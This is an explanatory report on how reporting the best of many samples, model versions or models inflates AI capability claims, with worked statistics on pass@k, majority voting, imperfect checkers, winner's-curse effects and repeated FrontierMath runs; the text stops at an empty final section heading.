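# How choosing the best of many samples and models affects AI capability claims

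## What gets selected, who selects it and when a claim is inflated

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, such as what share of a set of test problems it solves. Most now concern large language models, which write text and computer code and, as agents, carry out long tasks with software tools. A language model seldom does exactly the same thing twice, so anyone who measures one can run it many times, in several versions or alongside rival models, and must then choose which results to report. Reporting the best results can raise a score a great deal without any change to the model.

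Suppose a model solves a certain programming task on 20% of its attempts, and someone runs it ten times independently. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. Both the 20% and the 89% are correct, but a user has an 89% chance of ending up with a working program only if they run the model ten times and can tell a working program from a broken one. A user who can't tell them apart still has a 20% chance of picking one that works, despite paying for ten runs.

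The arithmetic of repeated tries holds for a single task with a fixed success rate, but it misleads when applied to an average over many tasks. In Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, on an average of 27% of tries. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The actual solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, however often it tries.

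### Why outputs vary, and how people count them

A language model writes one fragment of text (a token) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes less likely tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so its output should be repeatable, but commercial services still give varying answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on how many requests from different users the server processes together.

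The best sampling temperature can depend on how many attempts are allowed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their models did best on a single try at temperature 0.2 and best over a hundred tries at 0.8, since varied attempts are more likely to include a good one. Two figures for the same model may thus come from different settings.

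A sample is one output or, for an agent, one complete attempt at a task. Pass@1, the single-try rate, is the share of tasks a model solves on one attempt, averaged over attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of luck. Evaluators usually run a small benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) 8 to 32 times and report the mean, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

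Pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, for a pass@1 of 13%, and eight distinct problems across the two runs, for a pass@2 of 17%.

Computing pass@k doesn't require choosing among the samples, but best-of-n does, because the system produces n candidates and keeps the one that a checker rates highest. The checker is whatever judges the candidates at the time of use, and it may be a program, a second model or a person. A majority vote, which some papers write as cons@k, needs no checker and submits the most common of k answers. It works when the wrong answers are spread across many different answers. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the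 time, the vote will nearly always be wrong, and taking more samples makes that more likely.

The any-model count is broader still. It is the share of tasks that any model in a set solved at least once, on any run. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), this count was 57% for the benchmark's main tiers, while the best single run by any model reached 29%. Epoch AI advised people who wanted to use a model on such problems to look at the 29%, and took the 57% as a hint of what later models would solve reliably. Scores have since risen a lot, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports 97.6% on the hardest tier. But the two measures still differ on any benchmark where models solve some of the tasks and not others.

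### Four kinds of selection

Any best-of-many figure reports a result that a person or program selected. Whether others can get the same result depends on what information the selector had.

Selection is most benign when the user has the same checker. Lean, for example, is a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used Lean to discard the failures. With enough samples, the small model proved more theorems than GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, did in one try. Anyone with the same formal statement can run Lean too and get the same benefit. A person can also be the checker. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, will make up to four separate attempts at one task and show them all. As Vaughan (2026) points out in *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1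 Problem*, the programmer still has to choose among them manually, and reading the attempts takes time.

Choosing the best sample with the benchmark's own tests can raise a score much more than choosing it by the model's confidence. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a 2021 OpenAI model distinct from today's Codex agent, on 164 short programming problems. Each problem came with unit tests, which run the code and check whether it returns the right results. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the benchmark's tests were used to choose among them, but 44.5% when the choice was based on the model's own confidence. Without the tests, only about 7 points of the roughly 40-point gain remained. Chen and colleagues described pass@k, the measure that uses the tests this way, as a choice made by an "oracle" that knows the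 tests beforehand, and noted that a programmer using the model for autocompletion has no such tests.

Mathematics word problems show an even wider gap. In tests by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98% of the MATH problems when it was sampled 10,000 times on each. When a majority vote or a second model trained to score answers picked a single answer, accuracy stayed near 41%. A user with a new problem would usually not have found the right answer among the samples.

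A developer can also select among versions of a model. Each version's score reflects both ability and luck. If several versions have exactly equal ability and each is tested once, the top score probably belongs to one that had good luck, and it will tend to fall on a retest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The luck can be substantial. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), on the 198 questions of the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, different prompts and temperatures gave average scores from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. It would have been easy to publish only the 80%, and readers would have had difficulty detecting the omission.

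Hidden variants are versions of a model that a developer scores in private and never discloses. Meta tested 27 before one release. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, explain that outsiders cannot simply subtract the effect of picking the best variant, because it depends on how many variants there were and how alike they were, and outsiders know neither. Similarity matters because near-copies get lucky on the same questions, so they add little to the top score. The lucky part of a score doesn't help anyone who later uses the model, whereas a proof selected by Lean is valid even if it was found on the nine-thousandth try.

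The remaining kind of selection happens at publication. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results by an internal version of Astra, with a Lean certificate for each argument, and put the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The results are real, but ten successes do not give a success rate. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, immediately remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without reaching a solution. A cost per success that leaves out the failures is incomplete for the same reason. Public lists of AI achievements tend to share the problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that the community's register of AI work on the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős gives no count of problems attempted.

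Some reports include failures as well as successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) fixed a list of 68 open Erdős problems in advance, allowed $300 for each and counted the failures. Of the 68, 63 remain open, and the success rate of 3% per attempt puts the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, ten research problems set by other people, and published all ten attempts in *First Proof submissions* (2026). It thought at least five were probably correct, which lets readers estimate a success rate. It had also changed its mind about another, which it now believed was wrong.

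### When a claim is inflated

In this report, a capability claim is inflated if it omits the number of tries, versions, models or problems from which the result was chosen, or if its audience could not repeat the selection with similar resources. Selection counts as part of a system's capability if the product does it or the user can.

Under this test, the claim "the model solves the task 89% of the time" is inflated for everybody if it doesn't mention the ten tries. Adding "in ten tries, with unit tests to pick the winner" makes it fair to a programmer who has tests and can pay for ten runs. It is still inflated for someone who wants one reliable answer to a medical question and cannot judge which of ten answers is right. Whether a claim is inflated therefore depends on its audience as well as the number.

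Products increasingly do the selecting. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records that OpenAI offered the multiple attempts in Codex to paying subscribers as "Best-of-N". The maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, consider it entirely valid for a system to make several attempts at a fix and review them. They keep a separate leaderboard, with the same minimal software around every model, for people who want to compare models alone. That division seems right because the two leaderboards measure different things for different readers.

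Making more attempts does not always cost more, either. On a 2024 subset of SWE-bench, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per bug by a cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in total, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. This result easily meets the condition on cost. It meets the condition on the checker less easily, because the researchers used the benchmark's tests to identify correct attempts, and a programmer with a new bug may have no test that can do this.

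GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because the choice was between harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark organisation's standard harness and 99.9% in one built on OpenAI's own features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that any developer can call those features and that the better run was also cheaper. The 99.9% is therefore a fair claim about the model and harness together. The comparison that circulated with it, against 7.8% for the previous model, is inflated because the 7.8% came from the standard harness.

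Many claims disclose too little about how the score was produced, even before cost is considered. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complained after a week of four big model launches that developers publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, the prompts or the sampling strategy. A claim that is inflated in this sense can still be honest, and its number can be correct. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading laboratories advertise with their ability on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of tuning or strategic reporting. That result is evidence against the more cynical view of launch scores, but because it compares benchmarks, it is only indirect evidence about how many runs or versions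 were tried to get any one score.

### When one try is too few

For some tests, the danger is a score that is too low rather than too high. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could substantially help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Some of these evaluations measure the model alone, while others measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Developers use the results to decide what protections a model needs. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and matched safeguards to that rating. If an evaluation misses a capability, the developer may release the model with protections that are too weak.

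A model that succeeds 20% of the time is close to useless for an office worker, but it can be a serious threat if the task is writing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. An attacker with a private copy of the target software can test each attempt immediately and discard the failures. The threat is therefore described by the chance that at least one attempt works, which is 89% after ten tries and 99% after twenty. OpenAI reported both single-attempt and multiple-attempt results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. Three more attempts let Sol solve about another eighth of all the tasks, which a single-attempt test would have missed.

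How far a test should go in this direction depends on elicitation (the prompts, tools, budget and retries that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance) and on what the adversary can check. Exploits are easy to check, but a flaw in a laboratory procedure may show up only after weeks of work and the loss of materials. Ten candidate procedures are therefore little more useful than one to a person who can't tell which of them work. An adversary can also use several models. Vaughan shows ordinary programmers how to send the same repair task to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with a few lines of configuration.

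## Theory: how much taking the best raises a score

How much selection raises a score depends mainly on whether someone picks the best answer to each task or the best run of a whole benchmark. Picking the best answer to each task can raise a score from 20% to 89%, while picking the best run usually adds a few points because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Short calculations give the size of both effects, the gain from adding a second model, and the loss from a checker that makes mistakes.

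### Repeated tries

The 89% comes from a general formula. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious way is to draw k samples per task and record whether any is correct, but each task then yields a single yes or no, and the total can vary a lot between evaluations. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number of samples n, counted the c correct ones and computed

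1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Each group is a legitimate set of k tries, so the formula averages over every k-try experiment that the data contain. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per task for values of k up to 100.

Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through a case with ten samples, three of them correct, and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 21 of them include only wrong samples, so the estimated chance of getting at least one correct sample is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Putting the observed 30% success rate into the simple formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%.

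The simple formula comes out too low on average, as a small example shows. Suppose a model solves a task half the time and an evaluator draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The simple formula and the one from Chen and colleagues agree when both samples fail (0%) or both succeed (100%), each of which happens a quarter of the time. In the remaining half of cases, one sample succeeds, and the simple formula gives 75% while theirs gives 100% because the pair contains a success. The simple formula therefore averages 62.5%, while Chen and colleagues' formula averages the true 75%.

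The estimate can still be far off on a single task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives two conditions for using it: the samples must be independent, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. The samples are not independent if one search produces them all together, as in the method from *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), so the estimate may be slightly biased there.

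### Why the average is not enough

Very different benchmarks can share the same pass@1. In each row below, the model solves 20% of tasks on one try.

| Solve rates | 1 try | 2 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.2 | 20% | 36% | 89% | 100% |
| Half have p = 0.4, half have p = 0 | 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| A fifth have p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

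For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard. Extra tries add little on a task the model nearly always solves, and nothing on one it can't solve. Putting a published pass@1 into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit. The true figure may be far lower, as with the Llama model that reached 61% in ten tries when the formula gave 96%.

After many tries, further progress depends on the hardest tasks. If solve rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many unsolved. Iyengar gives the general rule that progress is slower when more tasks have solve rates near 0. If the density of tasks near 0 is proportional to 1/√p, ten times as many tries leave about a third as many unsolved.

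The number of tries can also change which model ranks higher. *Planning In Natural Language* includes a hypothetical example with three tasks, which can be read as a comparison of two models. One model solves the tasks on 0.1%, 70% and 90% of tries, and the other on 5%, 10% and 25%. On a single try, the first model leads 53% to 13% on average. With 20 tries per task, the second leads 84% to 67%, because the first still almost never solves the hardest task. The first model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, and the second is better for a user with a good checker and a budget for 20 tries.

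### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a developer runs several equally good versions of a model on a whole benchmark and publishes the top score. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves one score. For a version that solves 75% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points.

The versions' errors are usually correlated, since similar versions get lucky on the same questions. Let σ be the standard error and ρ the correlation between any two versions' errors. A standard way to write such errors, used for example in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026), splits each one into a shared part and a private part:

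error of version i = σ × (√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i)

Here S is luck common to all versions and Z_i is luck particular to version i. All of these are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances of the two parts add up to σ², and any two versions share only S, which gives the correlation ρ.

Choosing the top score doesn't exploit S, since S moves every score equally. It selects the version with the highest Z_i. The average of S is zero, so the expected excess over the true level is

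σ × √(1 − ρ) × E[max of n standard normals]

The last factor is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for a hundred. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral for calculating these values. Some work, including *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), uses the approximation √(2 ln n) instead, but for 27 versions this gives 2.57, which is more than a quarter too high.

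For 500 tasks at 75%, the expected excess in percentage points is:

| Versions tested | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

Meta privately tested 27 model versions before one release. If 27 versions each have a true score of 75% and only the best result is published, the published score averages 78.9% if their errors are independent and 76.2% if their errors are correlated at 0.9. In the independent case, a fresh test of the winner would give a lower score 27 times in 28, because the retest is a 28th draw from the same distribution. Beyond about ten versions, the similarity of the versions affects the published score more than their number does.

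The same calculation applies to a developer who runs one version many times and reports the best run. Picking the best complete run raises the score much less than picking the best answer to each task. If the model has a 75% chance of solving each task, two tries per task with a perfect checker solve 94% of them, while the best of a hundred complete runs averages only about 80%.

Larger benchmarks reduce the excess, but slowly. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove that among equally good models it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks, however the models are correlated, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For the 27 independent versions, reducing it from 3.9 points to 1.9 would take 2,000 tasks. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the excess comes from having a limited sample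 of questions, not from a model having seen them.

Rerunning the benchmark helps only in part. Suppose the model always solves 60% of the questions, never solves 10% and solves the other 30% half the time. Chance in the runs then has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which falls to 0.4 if the developer averages ten runs. The choice of questions contributes another 1.5 points, and no number of reruns removes that. (The two combine as squares, which is why they make 1.9 and not 2.7.)

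Selection inflates the top score most when the candidates are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) defines the selection premium as the expected top score minus the true level of the best candidate. For two equally good versions with independent errors, the premium is the 1.1 points in the table. If one version is really 4 points worse, the premium drops to about 0.1, because the worse version seldom wins. When versions differ in ability, testing them does find better ones, so it is sensible for a developer to try 27 versions and ship the best. Luck still inflates the winner's published score, but testing the winner on new questions would remove that inflation on average.

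### Adding another model

Adding a model raises the any-model count by the share of tasks that only the new model solves. Suppose two models each solve 70% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of tasks, so together they solve 91%. If their failures have correlation r, both fail on 9% + r × 21% of tasks. The second model then adds 21 × (1 − r) percentage points, which is 21 at r = 0, 10.5 at r = 0.5 and 4.2 at r = 0.8.

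When tries are limited, using a second model also means fewer tries with the first. Iyengar proves that moving some of the budget to a second model helps only if that model does better than the first on the tasks the first still fails. A weak model can meet this condition. On the benchmark where model A has p = 0.4 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the rest, a model B with p = 0.1 on the tasks A can't solve and p = 0 on the others has a pass@1 of only 5%. But after ten tries with A, ten more tries with A add 0.3 percentage points to the score, while ten tries with B add 33.

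Real pairs of models are much less complementary. On MATH, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B. On 38 of the 128 problems, each model's solve rate was below 5%. Mixing in the second model added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if the models' failures had been independent. Agents also share failures. All 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined failed to fix the same 26 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench.

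*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) contains the largest measurement of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models, the average was 60%, against 33% if models guessed at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The link with accuracy suggests that shared errors will persist as models improve, although the models in the study are now old.

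An any-model count gains nothing when two models both fail a task, whether they give the same wrong answer or different ones. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models missed, so their percentages don't show how often one model succeeds where another fails. The percentages are more informative about votes between models, where a shared wrong answer can win. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both whether models fail on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answer. It samples each model several times per question and divides the number of pairings in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Two models that fail on different questions therefore get a low score.

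Some apparent blind spots are mistakes in the benchmark. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 tested models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Even if each model missed 80% of questions, all 37 would miss only about three of the same questions if their errors were independent. All 37 models chose the same "wrong" option on one question, and 36 of them did on six more, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. When the answer key is wrong, adding a model can't increase the number of questions that at least one model gets right, unless the new model gives the key's wrong answer.

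### When the checker makes mistakes

So far, success has meant that at least one candidate is right, but a user also has to pick it out. Suppose a model is right on 20% of tries, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 tries, the checker accepts the 20 right answers and 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 20/24 of the time, or 83%. With more tries, the checker is more likely to accept something, but an accepted answer is still right 83% of the time.

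Iyengar gives the exact formula for a user who submits a random accepted answer. Let a be the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After N tries, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

which rises towards a ceiling of a/s. In the example a is 0.2 and s is 0.24. Ten tries give 78%, compared with a pass@10 of 89%. A small number of tries behaves almost as if the checker were perfect, and the gap opens later.

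The ceiling falls steeply on harder tasks. If a model is right on 1% of tries, only 17% of the answers accepted by the same checker are right. To raise this to 95%, the checker could accept no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Rejecting right answers also lowers the ceiling. If the checker accepted only half of the right answers in the original example, the ceiling would drop from 83% to 71%. With a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as Lean, rejecting some right ones only means that the user needs more tries.

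On a benchmark with mixed difficulty, more tries can make accepted answers less reliable. The table compares 100 tasks that all have p = 0.2 with 100 tasks split evenly between p = 0.4 and p = 0. The checker again accepts 5% of wrong answers.

| Tries per task | Equal tasks: right / wrong answers submitted | Mixed tasks: right / wrong answers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 4 | 20 / 4 |
| 10 | 78 / 16 | 46 / 24 |
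| 100 | 83 / 17 | 47 / 53 |

In the mixed case, the user has nearly all the available right answers after ten tries. Later tries go almost entirely to impossible tasks, where any answer the checker accepts is wrong, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 83% after one try to 47% after a hundred.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use this ceiling to argue that a cheap, weak model can't always replace a strong one by making more tries. If the strong model's single-try accuracy is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted answers that are correct, no number of tries lets the weak model catch up. They tested this on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval (the 164 problems from Chen and colleagues) and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the checker and much larger sets of tests to determine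 whether a program was really correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the larger sets more often. Many of these models could not have matched one try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

They then gave a correct program 1 point and subtracted between 0 and 8 points for a faulty program that passed the original tests. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models shown, even though making more tries didn't lower the score in itself. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. Likewise, in the mixed tasks above, the best number of tries is four if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns.

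The argument is sound because it rests on arithmetic and would hold for any model, but the height of the ceiling depends on the checker. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so better tests would raise the ceiling a lot.

Iyengar later measured something different, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Across 17 models on HumanEval, this share was larger for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier results because a strong model writes few wrong programs, even though the ones it writes are often close enough to correct to pass the tests. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its failures, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its failures passing, the figure is 88%.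 An evaluator therefore can't assume that a checker's error rate on one model holds for another.

Using a language model as the checker brings back the problem of shared errors. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the answers of others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question.

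A checker can even lower the score when there is only one candidate. In Iyengar's data from SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixed 32.5% of bugs in one attempt. Filtering that attempt through a model that judged patches lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### Majority votes and Best-of-Majority

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is right. Accuracy can rise before falling to that level. Suppose the model's wrong answers to any given task are all the same, and it is right 70% of the time on half the tasks and 40% of the time on the others. One sample gives 55% accuracy. A vote among 11 samples gives 58%, but a vote among 101 gives 51%, because the larger vote is nearly always wrong on the harder half.

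Best-of-n with a scoring model has a different weakness, which is that drawing more samples can lower accuracy. Suppose the right answer comes up on 20% of tries, and one wrong answer comes up on 0.1% of tries but gets a slightly higher score. Among ten candidates the overrated answer is almost never present, and best-of-n is right 88% of the time. Among a thousand candidates it appears 63% of the time and is chosen whenever it does, so accuracy falls to 37%. Accuracy therefore depends on how well the scorer judges the answers it rates highest, and this can vary between subjects. Iyengar reports that picking the candidate with the highest combined score from a set of judges and scoring models gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500. On GPQA the same method gave about 43%, less than relying on a single judge.

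Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that both weaknesses are general. They construct problems on which majority voting keeps failing however many samples it uses, even if it weights the votes with perfectly accurate scores. They also construct problems on which best-of-n with an imperfect scorer has a guaranteed loss that grows with the number of samples until it levels off. These are worst cases, and both methods may do better on ordinary tasks.

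Their remedy, Best-of-Majority, combines the two methods. It draws many samples, groups those with equivalent answers, discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, and picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. In the example above, a threshold of 15% would remove the overrated answer and keep the right one. Di and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold and enough samples, further sampling no longer worsens the worst case, and that no other method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor. In their experiments with a small Qwen model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, best-of-n tended to get worse as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both older methods from 200 samples on.

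The method's best threshold depends on how often the model produces the right answer, which a user with a new problem doesn't know. The method also requires answers that can be matched with one another, which is possible for final numbers but usually not for long programs. Its main drawback is that it discards rare answers. This is sensible when the scorer is unreliable, but with a reliable checker like Lean, it would discard a proof that appeared once in ten thousand samples.

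## Experiments that run the same test many times

How fast a score rises with more tries depends on how solve rates are spread across the tasks, which researchers can measure only by running the same test many times. In early experiments in 2024, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solved at least once often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tries. Each doubling of the tries then added about the same number of percentage points, and a model would eventually solve every problem if that growth continued.

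*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, scored 97.7% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. This was higher than GPT-4's score, but researchers had used the benchmark's answer key to choose the best of 256 answers to each question. Without the key, most of such a gain can disappear, as it did for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Some of the gain may also be luck, because answers in GSM8K are often small whole numbers, and one attempt in 256 may reach the right number by wrong reasoning. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing would hit the right answer at least once in 32 tries on 99.99% of questions.

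The gain from repeated sampling also depends on the score it is measured against. Song and colleagues ran HumanEval 128 times with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1.0, and the model averaged 31.8%. It scored 58.5% in a single run when it always took the most likely token. Some of the gain from repeated sampling at a high temperature therefore only recovers accuracy lost to the temperature. The best and worst of the 128 runs were 18 points apart, and even GPT-4-Turbo's were 11 points apart, so publishing the best complete run would have overstated either model's typical score. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues used scoring models to choose among the answers, and models with about 8 billion parameters could then match or beat GPT-4-Turbo on several benchmarks. Users could apply this method themselves because it needs no answer key.

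### The FrontierMath runs

In October 2025, Epoch AI tested the idea of steady growth on much harder problems. For the study, Greg Burnham made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's main tiers (Tiers 1–3). The correct answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very unlikely. With ten times the usual token limit, GPT-5's single-run score was 29%, compared with 25% under the usual limit. A bug made the model run at its medium reasoning setting instead of the high setting Burnham had intended. This probably made little difference, because the high setting scored only 2 points more in the standard set-up.

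The table shows the share of problems solved at least once and the gain from each doubling of the number of attempts. ChatGPT Agent is a 2025 OpenAI system that can browse the web.

| Runs | GPT-5 | Gain (points) | ChatGPT Agent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
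| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

GPT-5's gains shrank by about a point with each doubling of the number of runs, and Burnham guessed that the curve would level off below 50%. Had it kept gaining 5.4 points per doubling, it would have reached 56% after 32 runs and 100% after about 9,000. GPT-5 solved 134 of the 290 problems at least once, and on those it succeeded in about 63% of runs on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, two runs would have been enough to solve half of them.

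To check for rare successes, Burnham picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 was close to solving many of the unsolved problems, but it doesn't rule out a very low solve rate. If GPT-5 solved each of the ten once in a thousand tries on average, there would still be a 37% chance that all 1,000 attempts would fail. Burnham gave the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 tries to have an even chance of solving it, but Burnham would still count the problem as within reach.

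Burnham then pooled all 127 FrontierMath runs that Epoch AI had accumulated, in six groups: the 32 GPT-5 runs, 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, 20 of OpenAI's o4-mini, one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 52 of various models from Epoch AI's benchmarking hub and 6 miscellaneous ones. Together the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, which is the 57% any-model count. Of these 165 problems, 140 were each solved by at least two groups. The GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group did.

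Burnham concluded that models do not have very different skills, even across developers. The totals support this. If the failures of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent had been unrelated, the two alone would have solved about 72% of the benchmark, more than all six groups did. The count of 140 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because one model's runs could be in more than one group. For example, o4-mini had its own group but also appeared among the miscellaneous runs, so some problems may count as solved by two groups when the same model solved them twice. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also had only one run, in which it solved two problems that no other group did, and more runs might have solved others.

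ChatGPT Agent was the exception. It alone solved 14 of the 25 problems that only one group solved. Burnham attributes this to web search, which no other system in the pool had, because some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results from the literature. That is plausible, but nobody had run the same model with search switched off. Leaked answers seem an unlikely cause, although OpenAI conducted those 16 runs itself, funded the benchmark and holds the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 52% on the problems available to OpenAI with solutions and 42% on the rest, which isn't a statistically significant difference. On one problem, the same model found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. For a user, adding a tool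 can expand the range of problems a system solves more than adding another similar model.

### How the forecast held up

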